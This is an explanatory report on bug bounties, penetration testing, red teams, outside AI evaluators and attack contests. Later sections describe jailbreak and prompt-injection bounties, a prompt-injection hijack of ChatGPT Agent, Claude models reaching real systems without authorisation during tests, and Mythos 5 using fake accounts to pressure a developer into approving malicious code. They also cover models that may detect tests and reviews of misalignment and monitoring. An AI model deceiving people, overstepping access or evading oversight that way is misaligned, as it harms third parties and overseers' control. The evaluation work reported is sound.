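The developer's staff triage each incoming report. Most reports to Google don't lead to any bug that a product team has to fix, while some lead to several. Many smaller companies run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne, which expects them to respond within five days and finish triage within ten. Walshe and Simpson found in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* that organisations met this standard in 97 percent of responses on average, although five met it less than 20 percent of the time.

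Programs pay only the first person to report a bug because a hunter could otherwise share the finding with friends, who could all claim the reward too. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, point out that until the developer fixes the bug, other hunters can still spend time finding it and earn nothing. The median time to a fix in their HackerOne data was 52 days.

Anyone can join a public program, while a private program admits only invited hunters, usually chosen for their skills or record. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones, but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Public programs don't seem to get many more valid reports. In one version of the statistical model, a public program received about one more valid report a month than a comparable private one, though the estimate is imprecise. The median program received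 four. That helps explain why 79 percent of HackerOne's programs were private at the time. Most companies start with a private program and make it public if they like the results.

### The hunter's calculation

For a hunter who works for money, the value of a search is:

expected pay = (chance of being first with a valid finding × reward) − cost of searching

Suppose a search would take 40 hours and the hunter values an hour at $30, so the search costs $1,200. The hunter sees a 20 percent chance of finding a valid vulnerability worth $5,000 and, if there is one to report, a 70 percent chance that nobody else has reported it. The chance of earning the reward is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 percent. The expected reward is $700, so the search loses $500 on average. The developer would have to raise the reward to about $8,600 for the hunter to break even. The hunter could instead go to a new program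 that few people have searched. If the chance of being first with a valid finding is 30 percent there, the same $5,000 reward gives an expected profit of $300.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analyzed the reward records of 35 public programs on HackerOne. In its model, each bug a hunter finds in a program makes finding another less likely, while the rewards grow. The expected payoff at the k-th bug is the chance of finding that many bugs multiplied by the hunter's total reward at that point. For one hunter in one program, the chance fell roughly as k^−1.85 and the total reward rose as k^1.40, so the expected payoff fell roughly as k^−0.45. At the tenth bug, the total reward is about 25 times what it was at the first, but the chance of getting there is about 71 times lower, so the expected payoff is about a third as large.

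When Maillart and colleagues instead counted each hunter's bugs across all programs, the chance fell more slowly, as k^−1.05, and the payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19. So hunters earn more by finding the easy bugs in one program and then moving to another.

The model leaves out the effort of searching because the researchers had no good data on it. Including it would probably strengthen the conclusion, since later bugs presumably take longer to find. A more serious problem is that the model uses the share of hunters who reached each number of bugs as the chance of reaching it. Some of the others may have kept looking and failed, but some left, and the data don't show which did which.

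More direct evidence also indicates that hunters move between programs. Across the 35 programs, the number of rewards fell after launch roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch, so a typical program would pay about 40 percent as many rewards in its tenth week as in its first. Each new program launched in a given month was also associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month.

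Unlike Maillart and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programs on existing ones. Their data covered more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs, including private ones. They suggest that Maillart and colleagues may have confused cause and effect, because companies could be launching programs in response to the many reports that existing ones receive. However, this would make new programs look less harmful to existing ones than they really are, so it can't explain why Maillart and colleagues found a larger effect. The difference may come from the private programs, whose hunters are probably more loyal. Sridhar and Ng's estimate is also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mosk's finding that outside researchers moved away from the Glasswing firms' code supports Maillart and colleagues' general point.

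Maillart and colleagues advise programs to focus on recruiting new hunters instead of keeping successful ones. Each newcomer has somewhat different skills, and a program with twice as many hunters received a little more than twice as many bugs. But this is only a correlation, and a program with many bugs to find would attract many hunters anyway.

### Google's reward increase

Developers can also try to hold hunters' attention by paying more. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for its top tier, the most sensitive systems, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study mostly by Google's own researchers, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The data cover 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 hunters.

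The monthly number of vulnerabilities rose by about 13, from roughly 37 to 50, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 22 for the increase. The researchers also calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities divided by the percentage change in average pay per vulnerability. For all vulnerabilities it was 0.206. At that rate, doubling the pay would bring in about 21 percent more vulnerabilities.

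| Vulnerabilities counted | Increase per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Top tier | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Hunters found 0.33 top-tier vulnerabilities a month before the change and 3.33 a month after it, an increase of 900 percent. Average pay for these findings rose 124 percent, from $7,417 to $16,626. The maximum more than tripled, but most findings earn less than the maximum. Dividing 900 by 124 gives the elasticity of about 7.2.

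The interval is so wide because those monthly rates amount to only about six vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If hunters had found nine before the change instead of six, the elasticity would be about 4.6, and if they had found three, it would be about 15. The formula also exaggerates large changes that start from a small base. Measuring both changes against the midpoint between their "before" and "after" values gives an elasticity of about 2.1. I would therefore not rely on any particular value, but the increase in discoveries is too large to be due to chance.

 

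Google also made other changes to its program during those months, so the increase may not all be due to the money. In July 2024 it redrew the columns of the reward table, which could have affected which bugs its reviewers labelled top-tier. In October it opened a separate program for its cloud services, with similar rewards and fresh publicity. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs, the overall number no longer rose significantly, but the increases in top-tier bugs and exceptional reports remained. However, they also excluded bugs from special events and grants, which probably drew top hunters away from the ordinary program and made the effect look smaller.

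The researchers used two other Google programs, for abuse and for open-source software, as a comparison. Hunters found 367 vulnerabilities in them over the two years, and the monthly number rose by only 11 percent, from 14.9 to 16.5, which could easily be chance. The comparison is imperfect because average pay in these programs rose by 76 percent, even though Google hadn't changed their reward tables.

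Hunters active before July 2024 found more top-tier bugs afterwards, though not more bugs in total, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected their work. The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a small group were unusually productive. The study can't show whether these newcomers worked harder, had more skill or came from other companies' programs, or whether Google's staff would have found the same bugs.

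Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 on HackerOne, close to Google's overall figure, and concluded that hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. Google's results suggest another explanation. Many people report a bug they came across in their ordinary work, and a higher reward doesn't help them find more. Professional hunters can choose what to look for, and they do respond to higher rewards. Counting all valid reports equally, as Sridhar and Ng did, would mostly hide the difference between these groups. They acknowledge that they probably underestimate the elasticity because they had no data on severity.

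### What a bounty program costs

Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne programs in the winter of 2018–19. The average program received 156 valid reports a year and paid out about $84,000 ($230 a day), or about $540 per report. The average reward was $7,924 for a critical vulnerability and $225 for a low-severity one. Most programs cost $250 a day or less, but the media company Oath paid out almost $1 million a year.

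Walshe and Simpson estimated that hiring a software engineer in London cost about $65,000 in the first year, so the average program cost less than two engineers. Sridhar and Ng object that this leaves out the platform's fees, the cost of managing the program and the staff time for sorting reports. If 15 percent of reports are valid, staff have to read 1,040 reports to find 156 valid ones. At an hour per report and $50 an hour, both invented figures, sorting would add $52,000. Engineers can also fix the bugs they find, whereas a company that runs a bounty program still has to pay someone to fix them.

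Even secretive organisations have tried bounties. In April 2016 the US Department of Defense started a pilot program called Hack the Pentagon. Hackers reported 138 vulnerabilities, according to Walshe and Simpson, and the department later opened more of its systems to them. As with Google's program, the count doesn't show how many the department's own staff would have found.

### What AI developers pay for

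A reward table works best when each finding is a distinct flaw that the developer can check, pay for once and fix. Many AI flaws don't meet these conditions, so AI developers have narrowed their bounties to the flaws that come closest.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the filters on its models and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted applicants receive the questions and free access to a test version of Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic alone decides how much to pay, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Ordinary software vulnerabilities go to a different program.

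Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This keeps dangerous methods away from attackers, but other developers whose models have the same flaw may never hear about it.

OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The program covers prompt injections that hijack an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user, and make it do harm or leak the user's data. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500. To qualify, a hijack must work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it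 excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

OpenAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only get a model to use rude language. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that it occasionally runs private campaigns for more serious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which ran from April to June 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five biological safety questions with a single jailbreak. This is an extreme form of the first-reporter rule. If 100 equally skilled people enter and one is certain to succeed, each has expected winnings of $250 before costs, so the prize has to be large or people need other reasons to take part. OpenAI said it might also give smaller awards for partial success.

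Google opened a bounty program for its AI products in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related findings over the previous two years. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts the maximum reward at $20,000, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts it at $30,000, perhaps because it includes bonuses. At launch the program excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended). Google still wanted reports of these, but didn't think a reward program was the right way to handle them.

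Companies also disagree about who is responsible for prompt injections. GitHub holds users responsible for injections hidden in content they chose to give an AI tool, because they decided to trust that content. OpenAI will pay for some similar attacks. A hunter could therefore find much the same weakness in two companies' products and earn thousands of dollars from one and nothing from the other, so hunters have little reason to look for it in the second.

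### When reports cost almost nothing to write

AI tools have made searching for bugs much cheaper, so hunters can profit even when almost all their reports are worthless. In another invented example, an AI tool produces a report for $1, and one report in 200 earns $500. The hunter makes an average profit of $1.50 per report. If the developer's staff need half an hour to check each report, they spend 100 hours for every bug the developer pays for. The hunter has no reason to stop, because the time spent checking bad reports is the staff's and not the hunter's.

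Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or poor AI-written reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty program in April.

Google warned in March that AI-written reports were flooding its open-source program, one of the two comparison programs in the reward study. Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a bug, and others identified real coding mistakes in places an attacker couldn't reach (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some less important vulnerabilities. That wasn't enough, and on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities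 in its open-source products. Google said that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain, where an attacker could tamper with the software before it reaches users.

The same technology works well for Google's own staff. Keverenge notes that one of the company's AI agents has found more than 500 vulnerabilities in Google's web applications. Staff can check an agent's output before anyone else has to deal with it, and they have no reward to gain from sending a bad report.

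GitHub has kept its program open but changed who earns the most. It first began to insist on a working demonstration of each attack, and to give merchandise instead of money for minor findings. It allows AI tools as long as the hunter checks the results. Then, in July 2026, GitHub (2026) cut its public rewards and created a permanent invitation-only program with much higher ones:

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
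|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub previously paid any member of the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Hunters without a good enough record on HackerOne can now send up to four reports to establish one. This limits how many poor reports a careless newcomer can send, but it goes against the advice of Maillart and colleagues, who wanted programs to favour new hunters over established ones. Limiting poor reports and favouring newcomers conflict more than they did in 2016, because an unknown hunter is now much more likely to be forwarding a chatbot's output.

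In August 2026, Apple limited how many reports a hunter can have open at once (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). The cap gives hunters a reason to be selective, since a bad report takes the place of a good one. It also slows down productive hunters who have many valid findings, especially if Apple takes a long time to review them.

The curl project has tried the most remedies. Stenberg added a question about AI use to the reporting form, but people stopped answering it honestly after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed them in public, which helped somewhat. By July 2025, about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In January 2026, curl ended its bounty, which it had run since 2019.

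Report quality then improved sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reports that worthless submissions were no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. Almost all reports still involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models also improved during those months. Bugcrowd's experience somewhat supports the first explanation, because its customers were still paying in March and most new submissions there were poor.

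Maintainers can have more work even when the quality of reports improves. In May, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. If the share of real vulnerabilities was about the same as in 2024, the maintainers had four to five times as many to fix. Requiring proof or a good record doesn't reduce that number, because the reports are valid. Similarly, the developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, said that AI models were finding so many vulnerabilities, inside and outside Google, that the number had begun to affect how Google handled Android's security fixes.

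Developers can also respond by paying less for the bugs that AI tools find easily. Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former level but still offers up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits that breaks through all the browser's defences. SecurityWeek reports that Google nevertheless expects to pay out more in 2026 than in 2025, a record year.

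## Penetration tests, red teams and outside evaluators

Bounty hunters may neglect the parts of a system that take a long time to search. A developer can avoid this by choosing the testers and either paying for their time or giving them access that the public doesn't have. The developer then decides where they look and, often, how much others learn about the results. Control over the results has caused most of the disputes about this kind of testing.

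### Four jobs with similar names

Security firms use "penetration test", "red team", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and sometimes sell one under the name of another. The four kinds of work have different goals and deliverables.

A penetration tester might, for example, spend two weeks looking for as many exploitable weaknesses as possible in an online pharmacy's website, then deliver a list ranked by severity. The pharmacy's security staff may know about the test.

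A red team tries to reach a target, such as a prescription database, without the staff noticing. It may use three weaknesses and ignore 30 others. Its report describes the route it took and the points where someone could have caught it. In 2023 a red team from CISA broke into another US federal agency and went unnoticed for about five months. It got in partly through a web server that lacked a fix for a known vulnerability. A penetration tester would probably have listed that server too, but wouldn't have learned how long an intruder could go unnoticed.

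An evaluator measures what a system can or will do. If the pharmacy adds a chatbot, the evaluator might measure how often it recommends a dangerous dose and report that rate along with the test conditions. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models ask, for example, whether a model could carry out a cyberattack and whether it would ever start one that nobody requested.

An auditor starts with a developer's claim, such as "no employee can open a prescription without leaving a record", and checks whether the evidence supports it. Auditors might not attack anything, but they need documents and staff who will answer questions.

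### From scope to retest

In its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), the US standards agency NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, the pharmacy and the testers agree in writing on the systems in scope, the permitted hours, the forbidden techniques (such as any likely to take the site offline), whom to call if something breaks, and what the testers should do if they come across real patients' records. The pharmacy can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. If another company processes its payments, the testers need that company's permission or have to leave the payment system alone, even though a real attacker would ignore that limit.

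In the discovery phase, the testers map the pharmacy's systems and look for likely weaknesses. They then try to exploit those weaknesses to find out which ones are real. A successful attack often exposes systems that the testers couldn't see before, so they go back to discovery. They normally report a critical weakness immediately instead of waiting until the end of the test.

The final report gives the evidence, severity and a suggested repair for each finding. Once the pharmacy has made the repairs, the testers repeat the attacks that worked. A clean retest shows that those attacks no longer work. The testers don't search again for other weaknesses, so they could miss one that a repair introduced.

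Red-team exercises take longer, and only a few people at the client know about them. The European Union requires some financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration tests", which are red-team exercises by the definitions above. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, then review the attack with the defenders.

### The Multics evaluation

*Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), by Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force, is one of the earliest detailed public accounts of a penetration test. Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large computer, and its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to know whether people with secret clearance and people with top-secret clearance could safely share a Multics machine at the Pentagon.

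Karger and Schell broke the system's protection in several ways. They found that some trusted software routines didn't properly check what less trusted programs passed to them. They also wrote a program that repeatedly tested the computer's access checks. It ran for more than 1,000 hours and helped reveal that the hardware skipped a check under certain conditions.

They then showed that an attacker could plant a hidden entry point, or trap door, in the developer's own copy of the system, which the manufacturer would then deliver to its customers. A trap door in the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, could reinsert itself after someone removed it. Ken Thompson made this idea famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he credited it to an Air Force document.

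Karger and Schell concluded that Multics wasn't secure enough for open use by people with different clearances. They still thought its design was much better than those of other systems of the time, and that the Air Force could use it where all the users were reasonably trustworthy. A few successful attacks were enough to show that Multics was insecure, but the testers couldn't show that repairs had made it secure, because they had no way of knowing how many weaknesses they had missed.

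### How far testers agree

If two competent teams tested the same system and found the same weaknesses, a client could be fairly confident that few others remained. Clients seldom pay for the same test twice or publish the results, so there is little direct evidence from penetration testing itself of how often teams' findings match.

In the closest study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The reviewers found an average of 2.33, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't reliably better.

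With a detection rate this low, even two equally good reviewers will often report different vulnerabilities. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of finding any given vulnerability, independently of the other. The probability that both find it is 1/9, and the probability that at least one does is 5/9, so on average only a fifth of their combined findings will appear in both reports. Some vulnerabilities are usually much easier to find than others, which increases the overlap but also means that both reviewers tend to miss the same hard ones.

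Usability testers, hired to find where a product confuses people, agree even less. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (2004), Molich and colleagues had nine organisations test the email service Hotmail. The organisations reported 310 different problems, 75 percent of which appeared in only one organisation's report. Security testers should agree somewhat more, since whether an attack works is less a matter of opinion than whether a menu is confusing.

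AI evaluators can rank the same model differently because they give it different tasks. In December 2024, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45 percent of the American institute's hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. On the British institute's "apprentice-level" challenges, o1 solved 36 percent, while the best of the other models solved 46 percent.

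### What AI evaluators receive

An AI evaluator depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and often has little time with it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so the test couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

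Anthropic provided more information about the next version, Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days to run the model and could see its written reasoning. However, METR based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic had supplied, supplemented by its own tests, so much of the evaluation was closer to an audit.

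Evaluators also need to know which version they are testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (snapshots of an unfinished model) and the final release candidates. Early access leaves time to act on a finding, but the developer may change the model afterwards. Evaluators who wait until after the release can test what customers use, but their findings come too late to prevent the release.

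Removing safeguards lets evaluators learn more from the same number of tests. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and the model refuses 90 percent of those that get through, so 1 percent succeed. An evaluator who tries 50 independent requests has a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of seeing none succeed. With the filter off, they can expect about five successes, and can see how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model. Evaluators of real systems face the same problem whenever several safeguards work together.

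The last kind of access is to internal documents and data. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies would escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Few outsiders could compare these companies in this way, because companies don't normally show internal material to their competitors.

Tests without safeguards can also do harm if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been given to understand that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models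 ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed and that it came across while gathering material for METR. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious. Preparing for the outside review therefore helped reveal an incident before METR had read anything.

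### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, are two government bodies that regularly test advanced AI models. OpenAI described their work on its products in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and found two new security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made these useless to an attacker. But CAISI's testers combined them with a prompt injection and could then take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

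AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased versions of the safeguards and to models trained without the usual refusals, and let it switch off individual protections. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. This account comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to choose examples that ended well.

A government can also test a model without the developer's help if the developer has published the weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI needed no permission from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek couldn't edit the report. However, CAISI isn't necessarily neutral, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest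 in the success of American companies.

AISI's own testing has gone wrong at least once. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic had improved the training or because the models could tell they were in a test. If the models could tell, a good test result reveals little about how they will behave elsewhere, and repeating the test won't show which explanation is right.

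### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, where a model pursues unintended aims. The company argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that staff and automated monitoring would probably stop much of the harm that other kinds of misalignment might cause.

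In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They ran no tests and worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one. They call their review relatively lightweight.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence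 implied.

The reason for their agreement matters because it may not last. In simplified form:

risk = (chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe) × (chance that a capable model tries) × (chance that nobody stops it)

With invented values of 1 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent, the risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model raises the first value to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk rises 50-fold, to 2.5 percent. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's conclusion because today's models aren't capable enough will need a different argument for much more capable ones.

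In May 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

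On November 5, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the August report with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Its more useful finding was that the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The November work included a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text differed considerably between the autumn assessments:

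| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1: Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| October 20: misalignment section | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| November 5: research speed-up | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

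METR saw the most in November, but its readers could check less of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible concern for this subject. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence, so an outside expert who saw the missing material might reach a different conclusion.

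### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The November assessment came out of Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators, unlike ordinary ones, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to staff directly. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety promises, which nobody can learn from testing a finished model.

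Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. The team has six people, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each examines an agreed subject:

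- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to undermine the methods for aligning or controlling them, during training, testing and internal use.
- Transluce has six weeks on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

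The two companies' terms differ most on access. An evaluator with broad access can follow up an unexpected clue, while one with an agreed subject may have to ask first. Both companies can redact confidential information. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication, in line with the principles it set out in September, when it asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists seven such principles. The delay resembles coordinated disclosure in software, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company has broken a promise, because publishing that immediately puts outsiders in no more danger.

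OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency". METR has a similar right at Anthropic. It can disclose that the company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If assessors lacked this right, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor had found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

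Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program fell far short of what the company had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but also praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily. Both companies' arrangements were only weeks old at that point, and the OpenAI pilots had not yet produced a report.

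### Can an evaluator be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and that METR is too small for the job. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access whenever it likes.

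METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what the company wants to hear. It publicly rejected the reasoning in two of Anthropic's risk reports, even though Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of the reviews, and it did the Mythos 5.1 assessment without pay. But the concern about authority remains, because an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be careful about how it criticises the company, even if nobody threatens it.

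Payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest with Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, and that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. It says it is paying directly because neither kind of funding exists yet.

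The case for accepting these conflicts is that nobody else sees the evidence. A fully independent researcher can test a released model, but couldn't have read the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that people also question whether the science of evaluation is good enough yet. More independence wouldn't improve the science. For now, outsiders probably learn more with evaluators who have deep access and known conflicts than they would without those evaluators, as long as the evaluators can say what they weren't allowed to see or publish.

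A shared fund would remove the problem of payment, but a company could still refuse to let the evaluators in unless a law required it to. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026. It requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law in the US to do so. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, the law will ensure that someone checks their claims, but the auditors will still have a reason to keep their clients happy.

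## Public attack contests

In a public attack contest, an organiser invites anyone who registers to attack a chosen system, then announces who succeeded. Contestants don't need the developer's trust and, unlike hired testers, don't risk losing a client if they embarrass the developer. But the organiser's rules largely determine what contestants find.

### How the rules shape the findings

The organiser chooses the target, goal, time limit and prize. The organiser also chooses the referee, the person or program that decides whether an attack counts. Pwn2Own, which the Zero Day Initiative runs a few times a year, is the best-known regular contest for ordinary software and devices.

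On July 21, eleven weeks before the October 2026 contest in Cork, the Zero Day Initiative published the targets and rules in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Contestants could therefore do most of their searching for flaws at home and arrive with attacks they had already built. That much notice makes difficult attacks possible, whereas people who first hear about a contest on the day will mostly use tricks they already know.

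The Pwn2Own contest had more than 60 entries. Zero Day Initiative drew lots for the order of the attempts, which matters if two teams have found the same vulnerability. According to *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026), the contestants revealed 98 different zero-day vulnerabilities (ones the developer doesn't yet know about) and won $1,262,000. That is an average of about $12,900 per vulnerability.

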